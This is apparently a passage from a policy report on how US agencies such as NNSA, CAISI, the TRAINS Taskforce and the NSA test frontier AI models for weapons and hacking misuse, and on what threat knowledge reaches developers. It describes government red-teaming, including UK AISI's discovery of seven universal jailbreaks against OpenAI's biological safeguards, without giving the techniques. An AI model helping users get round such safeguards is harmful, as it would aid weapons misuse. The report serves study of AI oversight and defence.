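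The classifier covers only part of the traffic, which limits what it can catch. Anthropic did not say how large that part is, but if it were 10%, the classifier would catch a single harmful conversation about 9.5% of the time. If a user had 20 such conversations, each with the same independent chance of being caught, it would flag at least one of them 86% of the time. On these assumptions, the classifier is much more likely to detect a long project than a single dangerous question. This advantage shrinks if the user writes in a way that the classifier consistently misses.

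### Is nuclear knowledge the main obstacle?

One reason to doubt the value of this work is that the basic science of nuclear weapons is old and much of it is public. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. If a student could do that with the sources available then, an AI model that explains the same physics may add little.

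The episode can also support the opposite conclusion. The US government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute, although all his sources were public. Officials evidently thought the combined information was more dangerous than the separate facts, and AI models can quickly find and combine scattered facts. Phillips also produced only a paper design. A group trying to build a weapon would face engineering problems that his sources may not have covered, and a model that could answer questions about those problems would offer more than a library does.

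A second doubt is whether hazardous knowledge is a malicious actor's main bottleneck. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports on workshops that the industry body held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It concludes that the main bottleneck is instead access to high-quality nuclear material. The Forum therefore suggests that it may be better to focus on strengthening security at nuclear facilities than on what AI models can do.

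For example, if a group has a 90% chance of producing a workable design from public sources and a 0.1% chance of obtaining the material, its chance of doing both is 9 in 10,000. A model that made the design certain would raise this to only 10 in 10,000, whereas a model that doubled the chance of obtaining the material would raise it to 18 in 10,000.

The argument applies better to thieves than to governments. A state that can enrich its own uranium doesn't need to steal any, and a model might help it with production as well as design. Anthropic's threat model for advanced misuse covers such help, including "a substantial acceleration in existing processes". The Forum did not study weapons development in detail because its experts warned that doing so would be difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. Its workshops dealt instead with the theft of material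 and the sabotage of facilities.

The filter may not fully cover those two threats. The Forum's experts worried that AI could piece together public documents to find weaknesses at a nuclear site, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. These conversations need not mention how a weapon works. The Forum also found it difficult to identify knowledge in this area that is harmful by itself, as some knowledge in biology and chemistry is. A list of indicators of weapons development could easily miss someone planning a theft, although an AI company's other safeguards might detect the planning or the deception. Radiological weapons raise a similar difficulty because they don't require bomb-grade material or a nuclear design. NNSA's tests covered radiological risk, but Anthropic describes the classifier only in terms of nuclear weapons.

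A third doubt is how much NNSA's experts could learn from the red-teaming. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, it trains Claude on public web pages, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. A model cannot repeat a secret weapon design that was not in its training data. If the experts asked for secrets and received none, they may have learned only that the secrets were not in the training data, which they could have guessed.

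A more useful test is whether a model can work out a secret detail from public facts, and only experts with security clearances can judge whether its answers are right. A good result would apply only to the model tested. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not work out a design detail in 2024, that would be little reassurance about Opus 4.6, so NNSA would have to repeat the tests as models improved. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do not specify which models NNSA had tested or when.

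This problem affects the classifier less. It checks for signs that a user wants help with a nuclear weapon, and those signs can be present whether or not Claude can answer. It could therefore alert Anthropic to a person with dangerous intentions even while the model was too weak to help them.

### Did other companies adopt the filter?

A malicious user Anthropic bans can try another company's model, so the filter would reduce the overall risk more if other developers used it too. In August 2025 Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and hoped other companies would build similar safeguards with NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily build them.

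No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the filter or has built its own from NNSA's list. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update mentioned classifiers as a possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work, but did not report that any other member had adopted one for nuclear risk. It still listed shared nuclear tests that avoid classified information as future work, and described "substantial uncertainty" about what further measures might be needed and whether the AI or nuclear industry was better placed to take them.

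Some companies may have adopted the filter without saying so. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum releases material from this work only after domain experts review it, because publications about AI and nuclear threats can be hazardous. A developer might also prefer not to tell users what it monitors.

Adoption may be harder than Anthropic's spokesperson suggested. The list of indicators came from NNSA, which presumably decides who else may have it. NNSA's staff tested Claude for a year before they produced the list, and then repeatedly checked the classifier's labels. A second company could start from the existing list, but it would still want nuclear experts to check its own classifier, and those experts have limited time. The method also works only where a company can see the conversations, so it cannot cover open-weight models that people run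 on their own computers.

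## What does the TRAINS Taskforce do, and what reaches the developers?

NNSA's nuclear filter came from its work with one company on one kind of weapon. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce brings together experts from many US agencies to test AI models for several kinds of misuse. CAISI chairs the taskforce and deals with the companies. Officials have explained how this is supposed to work, but they have published almost nothing about what the taskforce has done.

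### Members and tasks

CAISI launched the taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA; the Energy Department, including ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

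The Department of Energy (2024) published the same announcement with the names of its ten participating laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain US nuclear weapons under NNSA. The other seven are Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members are supposed to develop new tests and assess national security risks together, and to take part in red-teaming. Each agency contributes experts, equipment and other resources.

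Joint work can help when no single agency understands a whole attack. Suppose a model could help someone break into a chemical plant's computers and then cause a leak. An NSA analyst may know how attackers get into such networks, and an engineer at a national laboratory may know which valve they would have to open. If the two test the model separately, each can report how much the model helps with one part of the attack, but neither can tell which part is the bottleneck.

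Little is public about the people who do this work, but Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named its two representatives in December 2024 (PNNL, 2024). They were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before release, and Hodas said its work could show which safeguards a model needs. The laboratory described both by their work on AI, not on weapons or intelligence. Other member organizations may well have sent weapons specialists, but outsiders can't tell how many people on the taskforce have the classified knowledge that developers lack.

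By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its growth is hard to measure because the original announcement named six agencies in its summary, or eight if the Pentagon's AI office and the cybersecurity agency are counted separately. NIST has not said which ones joined later. The NSA was the only intelligence agency on the founding list, which did not include the CIA or the FBI, although both collect information about people who might attempt a chemical or biological attack.

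TRAINS is also separate from President Trump's AI task force. That group of advisers met in November 2026 to discuss how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### How the October 2024 memorandum divided the testing

On 24 October 2024, about four weeks before the taskforce launched, the White House (2024) issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that set out which agencies would test models and for what. Its section on testing does not mention TRAINS, but NIST presented the taskforce as a way to implement the memorandum.

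Under the memorandum, CAISI would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release. These would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act autonomously. The Energy Department would lead tests for nuclear risk, including unclassified ones. Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields, which would also be voluntary for companies.

| Risk | Agency | Task | Deadline |
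|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | "Seek to develop" rapid tests, both classified and unclassified | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete the first evaluations of a frontier model | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
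| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Write a roadmap for future classified tests | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project that could run classified tests | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA's facilities had to be able to run tests that used Restricted Data and classified information about threats. The Energy Department had to create automated tests, update them regularly, and build a way for human experts to question a model directly. It also had to work out the legal and technical steps for quickly moving a company's model into a secure facility. Testers would try each model largely as the developer had built it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow subject). Testing a fine-tuned model gives some idea of what a state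 could do with a stolen copy.

The first nuclear evaluations had to be finished within 30 days of NNSA receiving a model at the right level of classification. The 30 days did not include reaching an agreement and setting up a secure copy, which probably took Anthropic and NNSA about two months in 2024. The whole process could therefore take about three months, and a developer might have a newer model ready by then.

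The White House asked for less classified testing on chemistry and biology. The agencies had seven months to write a plan for it and nine to set up a pilot project, but no deadline for running a classified test on an actual model. Other countries might mistake the tests for weapons research, because someone who learns that government scientists are secretly working out how an AI model could help make a pathogen can't easily tell whether they want to prevent an attack or prepare one. The plan therefore had to include safeguards against that misunderstanding.

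All of these deadlines came after President Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so most of the work fell to his successor's officials. The deadlines are evidence of what the White House wanted, but they do not establish that the agencies built the tests on time.

The White House also required any agency that tested an AI system to send its results to CAISI within 30 days, subject to the rules that protect classified and controlled information. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, CAISI would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending fixes. CAISI had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, including for their ability to speed up work on chemical or biological weapons. It had to give the developers feedback on the risks it found and on possible remedies.

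Some useful knowledge could still fail to reach a developer. Secrecy rules might stop a result before it got to CAISI. If the NSA found something worrying that fell short of significant harm, the memorandum did not guarantee that the company would hear of it. The feedback a developer could expect was about its own model. The White House told Homeland Security to supply "threat and risk information" on chemical and biological weapons to help agencies plan and interpret classified tests. Developers, however, would get such knowledge mainly through the general guidance on testing for misuse that CAISI had to write for the whole industry.

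### From a company's model to an expert's comment

A developer enters this system by signing a voluntary agreement with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. CAISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

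Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with testing agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes these as partnerships with the same three companies, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware is probably right, because the partnerships NIST announced in 2024 were with OpenAI and Anthropic.

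Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website without explanation (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Reuters). The deletion did not necessarily mean the programme had ended (*The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, The Next Web). Two people familiar with CAISI later said it was still testing frontier models (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Transformer).

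Once a company has an agreement, it often gives CAISI a version of its model with reduced safeguards or none, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. Suppose a model could answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions, but its safeguards block nine answers in ten. A tester would get about eight answers and might conclude that the model was nearly harmless, while a malicious user who bypassed the safeguards would get all 80. The tester also needs the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

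The table sets out the rest of the route, and how much of it officials or companies have confirmed.

| Step | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The company signs an agreement with CAISI | NIST has announced agreements with five companies | Documented |
| The company supplies a model with reduced safeguards | NIST says developers do this "frequently" | Documented in general, but not model by model |
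| Experts from other agencies join the tests | NIST says they "may participate" | Documented as a possibility |
| The tests take place in a classified setting | NIST says the agreements "support" this | Documented as a possibility |
| The experts comment through TRAINS | NIST says they do so "regularly" | Documented, but NIST does not say who receives the comments |
| CAISI gives feedback to the company | NIST announced plans for this in 2024, and OpenAI has described some results | Documented |
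| The feedback includes the experts' comments | Nothing | Inferred |
| The company learns about a threat, and not only about its model | Nothing | Inferred |

NIST said that the agreements allowed for testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW went further, reporting that the models "will be tested in classified environments". Under the terms NIST described, a company could sign an agreement and have CAISI test all its models on unclassified systems.

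The most important uncertainty is who receives the experts' comments. NIST's wording could mean the developer, CAISI or other agencies. If the comments stay inside the government, TRAINS mainly helps officials understand AI models. Some comments probably reach the developers, since CAISI gives developers feedback and would have little reason to leave out useful advice it was free to share. But CAISI might pass on a conclusion without the knowledge behind it.

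Suppose an NSA analyst knows from intercepted messages that a group of hackers can break into a certain kind of network but is always caught soon afterwards. She can't reveal this, but she advises CAISI to test more carefully whether a model can help intruders stay hidden. CAISI finds that the model is good at this and tells the developer, which can then strengthen the relevant safeguards. The developer has benefited from secret intelligence without seeing it. But it doesn't know that the group exists, or that staying hidden matters more than the other skills CAISI tested. When it builds its next model, it may put just as much effort into guarding against a skill the hackers already have.

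With CAISI as a go-between, a company can negotiate once instead of separately with ten agencies, and a small agency can contribute an expert without running its own testing programme. But each extra handover can remove detail. NNSA repeatedly checked the results of Anthropic's classifier and commented on them, so the company could correct it in stages. An expert on the taskforce, by contrast, may never exchange a message with the engineers who would act on the advice. The companies also have no legal duty to act on what CAISI tells them.

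### The public record so far

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some were of advanced models that developers had not released, and others took place after release. NIST did not say how many models this covered. If CAISI counts hacking and biology tests of the same model as two evaluations, 40 evaluations could cover only 20 models, or fewer if it tested each model in more areas. If CAISI did all the work after signing the first agreements in August 2024, it completed about two evaluations a month.

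Other agencies' experts "may participate" in the evaluations, so they could have joined all 40 or only a few.

CAISI also hasn't published every evaluation it has completed. It has published several reports on Chinese models, whose developers are not among the five companies with agreements. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, it rated that model the most capable from China at its release in November 2025. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These findings are mostly about competition between the two countries, and an American developer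 would learn little from them about who might misuse its model.

No agency or company appears to have publicly credited any particular evaluation, test method or safeguard to TRAINS. Some members have done relevant work, but their membership alone doesn't show that the work was the taskforce's. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study of biological risks with OpenAI in July 2024, four months before TRAINS existed. NNSA had begun testing Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic describes the nuclear classifier as the product of its partnership with NNSA.

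The clearest public example of CAISI's feedback helping a company also has no known link to the taskforce. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes the company's work with the US and British institutes. According to CyberScoop, the institutes studied ChatGPT's abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and other areas relevant to national security, and CAISI's work helped uncover two new vulnerabilities. These findings concern OpenAI's own product, not an adversary. CAISI may not have needed other agencies' help, since it has its own scientists who specialise in machine learning and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

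Later company documents contain even less. In mid-2026 Transformer compared what UK AISI and CAISI had contributed to the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The cards listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI.

A developer may have received help from TRAINS without saying so publicly. It may not be allowed to describe the result of a classified test, or it may credit CAISI for the taskforce's advice because CAISI is the body it deals with. But Anthropic has said publicly, without revealing any nuclear secrets, that NNSA tests its models and gives it general guidance. A developer that had received comparable help from TRAINS could probably have said so too, so the lack of any such statement makes it somewhat less likely that any developer has.

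Companies seldom document their responses even to published findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other outside groups, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response. Some companies may have made changes without announcing them or saying what prompted them.

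That figure allows a rough estimate of how likely it is that TRAINS findings would leave no public record. If the taskforce had passed on ten significant findings, and companies had publicly documented their responses at the same rate as in the study, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no documented response (0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). With 20 findings, the chance would fall to about 5%. The true chances are probably higher, because companies can say less about classified findings than published ones. The taskforce could therefore have given developers a handful of valuable warnings without leaving a public record, but it is less plausible that it has done so dozens of times.

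## How does the secret US threshold for AI hacking ability work?

For hacking, the US government has chosen the method that gives developers the least information. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA uses classified tests to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine a covered model before releasing it. Both the threshold and the framework that governs this arrangement are secret.

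### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the scheme. They first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks that testers give to every model and score in the same way. A hacking benchmark might require a model to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, or move from one computer on a network to the next. The order doesn't list the tasks, but they could involve flaws that intelligence agencies have kept secret.

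The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and other defence officials. That could mean choosing the threshold or ruling on a particular model. The Director probably does both, since developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. The order contains no right of appeal.

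The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model a month or more after those partners do, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government only a week. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

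The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. Another section of the order directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Covered models are useful for defence as well as dangerous, because a model that is good at finding flaws can help a hospital fix its software before an attacker finds the same flaws.

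How much a developer learns depends mainly on a clause in the order that has officials share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". "Such assessments" most naturally means the results of testing a model, and may not include the tasks or the threshold. Under this clause, an official could send a company a detailed breakdown of scores, if secrecy rules allowed, or a single word. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue under it for more information.

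Under its last clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The scheme covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and its developer would learn nothing about biological misuse from the process. The October 2024 memorandum had set out classified testing for nuclear, chemical and biological risks as well.

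### The framework that nobody outside can read

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a White House official on 4 August as saying that the agencies had met their deadline. Talks about the next steps were under way. But the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained so in mid-October. By then Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was asking which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect UK AISI, which also tests American models before release.

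The press has reported a few details. Companies can submit closed models (those people can use only through the company's own service), and the government reviews them under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The framework explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release. In August the White House told leading developers that the testing programme would exclude models released with open weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

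This exclusion hurts the developer of an open-weight model more than it hurts the government. The NSA can download the model after release and test it without anyone's permission. A developer warned before release could still decide to keep the weights private, but after release it cannot recall the copies.

No official list of participating companies is public. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers about the voluntary tests. He didn't name the companies, confirm that any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model, or say whether the pre-release arrangement was fully running. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, also reported that the agency had a key role in the programme and that Kosiba hadn't named the participants.

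Kosiba was talking about more than testing, since he also said that rapid progress in AI was pushing the NSA to acquire and use the technology faster. Access could mean that NSA staff use a model on the company's servers, run a copy on a government system, or test the security of classified networks with it. Giving the NSA the access it wants would not by itself improve any company's threat model, because an NSA analyst who uses a model for her daily work learns what it can do, but its developer may learn nothing about hackers.

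### What a developer can learn from a verdict

A one-word verdict can still be informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model would substantially help skilled hackers. The table shows how a verdict should change that estimate under two possible thresholds (all the numbers are invented).

| Threshold | Dangerous models it covers | Other models it covers | Developer's estimate after "covered" | Developer's estimate after "not covered" |
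|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| High | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

A "not covered" verdict should reassure the developer a good deal if the threshold is low, but if it is high, there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that the model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't know which threshold the NSA uses can't tell how much the verdict should reassure it. It also doesn't know what the NSA designed the threshold to detect. If officials set it to pick out models that defenders should have early, a model below it could still help many criminals.

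The verdict also doesn't show which skills put a model over the threshold. Suppose the benchmark scores each model out of 100 on four skills, and the threshold is an average of 60. Model A scores 90 for finding flaws, 90 for exploiting them, 50 for moving through a network and 30 for staying hidden. Model B scores 65 for each. Both average 65, so both are covered, but A's developer should watch mainly for requests about finding and exploiting flaws, while B's has to guard against giving help with all four skills.

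The NSA could build its knowledge of real attackers into such a benchmark without sharing any of it. If it knew of hackers who could break into networks but always got caught, it might give half the marks for staying hidden and divide the rest equally among the other skills. Model A's score would fall to 53 and Model B's would stay at 65, so only B would still be covered. Neither developer would know that secret intelligence had changed A's result.

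It is also unclear whether a developer could change a verdict by improving its safeguards. The order covers models' capabilities and does not specify whether the NSA tests them with their safeguards on. If testers use a version without safeguards, even an excellent filter would not change the verdict. That would be reasonable for a measure of ability, but the company would need a separate test to find out whether the filter worked.

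The next table sets out what a developer would need in order to act on the NSA's findings.

| Information | What the developer could change with it | Position under the order |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Its release plan, including early access for the government and partners | Developers can ask for it |
| The overall score | Its forecast of what the next model will be able to do | Officials may share it "as appropriate" |
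| A score for each skill | Which requests the model refuses and which ones staff monitor | Officials may share it "as appropriate" |
| The version tested, with its tools and time limits | Its own tests, so that it can try to reproduce the result | Not mentioned |
| Conversations in which the safeguards failed | The safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Which attackers lack which skills | Its threat model | Not mentioned |

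The first five kinds of information are about the model. Only the last is threat knowledge that developers cannot get themselves, and the order neither requires nor forbids the NSA to provide it.

A developer might infer some of officials' concerns from what they ask. If officials pressed it to include water companies among the trusted partners, it could guess that they were worried about attacks on water systems. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models and what their own red-teaming found, and those questions might also hint at officials' concerns. But a hint is a poor basis for an expensive safeguard, because officials may have ordinary reasons for what they ask.

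The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. This might give companies more usable knowledge, since a developer could learn about particular flaws and check whether its model can exploit them, though it would not necessarily learn who was trying to exploit them. The clearinghouse was due by 2 July, but as of 9 July the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for it, since the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

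### Is the scheme really voluntary?

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. Conner, who also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public use, which Conner sees as a threat to every other developer. He also argues that secrecy invites abuse, because a president could favour some trusted partners, or one company over its rival, without anyone finding out.

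The administration rejects regulation of this kind. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that it wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" that could slow innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. The order's no-licensing clause partly supports him, but it only limits what officials can do under section 3. It does not stop them from using other powers, such as export controls, against a developer that refuses to cooperate. Companies may therefore feel compelled to follow the order even though it is legally voluntary.

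The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best public evidence of how the threshold works in practice. OpenAI had intended to release the models to everyone, and showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

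This is strong evidence that a government request can delay a major release. OpenAI changed its plan because officials asked, and said so publicly. The delay had lasted 12 days when Axios reported that the government was content. The release sequence also resembled the one in the order, with the government first, then trusted partners, then everyone else.

It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI needed permission. The company described a request, and nobody has shown what would have happened if it had refused. "Green light" was a journalist's phrase, and it could mean formal approval or officials telling the company they had no further concerns. As Conner suggests, OpenAI may have feared the treatment Anthropic had received two weeks earlier, but it also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer and avoid blame for a cyberattack. A person familiar with the discussions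 told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

The episode also can't show how the finished scheme works, because it ended more than three weeks before the framework was complete. OpenAI's public statements describe the company telling the government about its models. They don't mention a classified threshold, a ruling by the NSA, or officials telling the company about hackers. A better test of whether the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that declined to take part, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences, but no such case is public.

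The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make the reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and would also test whether the model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A company could generally release its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

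Under that bill, developers would lose some freedom but might learn more, because a recommendation, unlike a verdict, has to be detailed enough to follow. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace these reviews. Other proposals would instead rely on outside assessors and published criteria.

### A shared warning about cryptography

Government agencies and AI companies have also assessed a threat together and told the public only their conclusion. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the main civilian cyber-defence agency issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and communications secret. They said that American "SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal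 agencies in September to use for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.) After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name the companies or the affected systems.

On the same day, the NSA issued a separate warning, which ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* covered alongside the joint statement. The agency said the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems". It urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to its report in the Hindustan Times, *‘Do not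 ignore this’: US tech companies urge adoption of advanced encryption*.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the statements were about different questions. Spies can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have a way to break the encryption. If a file must stay secret for 20 years and someone can break its encryption 10 years from now, a spy who copies it today will be able to read it 10 years too soon. This is a good reason to change the encryption now, even though there is no immediate threat.

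This explains how both statements could be true, but not why the companies suddenly wanted to move faster. Security experts had known about the danger to stored data for years. Yet Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, moved its deadline for the change from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details. Seven other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined Cloudflare in backing the government's advice.

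The new information probably went beyond the research that Anthropic had published two days before the agencies' statement. Anthropic's unreleased models had found a theoretical method of attacking the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. For the key sizes that people use, the method was far slower than existing attacks, according to the company's announcement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance left those standards in place and referred to discoveries by several companies, but they could not establish whether the agencies had Anthropic's work in mind. It would have been odd for officials to tell everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards faster if those standards were their main worry.

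Most of the known information in this case went from the companies to the government. The companies shared what their models had discovered. The NSA said publicly that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, but it gave no details. It may have told the companies more in private. Prince did not say who had briefed Cloudflare.

Organisations could act on this warning without knowing the secret, because the fix already existed and was worth making anyway. A bank can install post-quantum encryption without learning which older method has a weakness. The NSA told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone had broken them. But if the NSA decides that an AI model is "covered", the developer has no standard fix to install. It has to work out which of the model's skills matter to which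 attackers, and it needs the details to do that.

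## What have governments contributed on biological, chemical and cyber misuse?

Outside the nuclear field, developers credit governments mainly with finding flaws in their safeguards. The most detailed accounts are the statements that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025 and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the July 2025 system card for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. Other documents give much less detail. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, for example, only lists CAISI and UK AISI among the organisations that have tested its models.

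| Kind of contribution | What the two companies describe | Government body |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | No clear example | None |
| Test | A laboratory trial in which novices used ChatGPT | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Expert judgement of results | A view that OpenAI's biological safeguards had become much stronger | UK AISI |
| Safeguard flaw | Seven ways around the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent | UK AISI |
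| Safeguard flaw | Two security flaws in ChatGPT agent | CAISI |
| Safeguard flaw | A range of weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Only a statement that testing took place | Anthropic's list of outside testers | CAISI and UK AISI |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and Microsoft signed a similar one with UK AISI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work would include testing the company's models and assessing their safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Her statement describes planned work and is not evidence of what either government has contributed since.

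### Flaws in safeguards

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, a model with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check ChatGPT's answers. The testers reported what worked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again.

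In four rounds of testing, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. By September, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of them about GPT-5. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had improved substantially. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before the attack was ready. OpenAI had switched off banning for the testers and given them information that outsiders don't have. The number of flaws they found therefore reflects what skilled insiders could do, and a terrorist with an ordinary account would have found such flaws much harder to discover.

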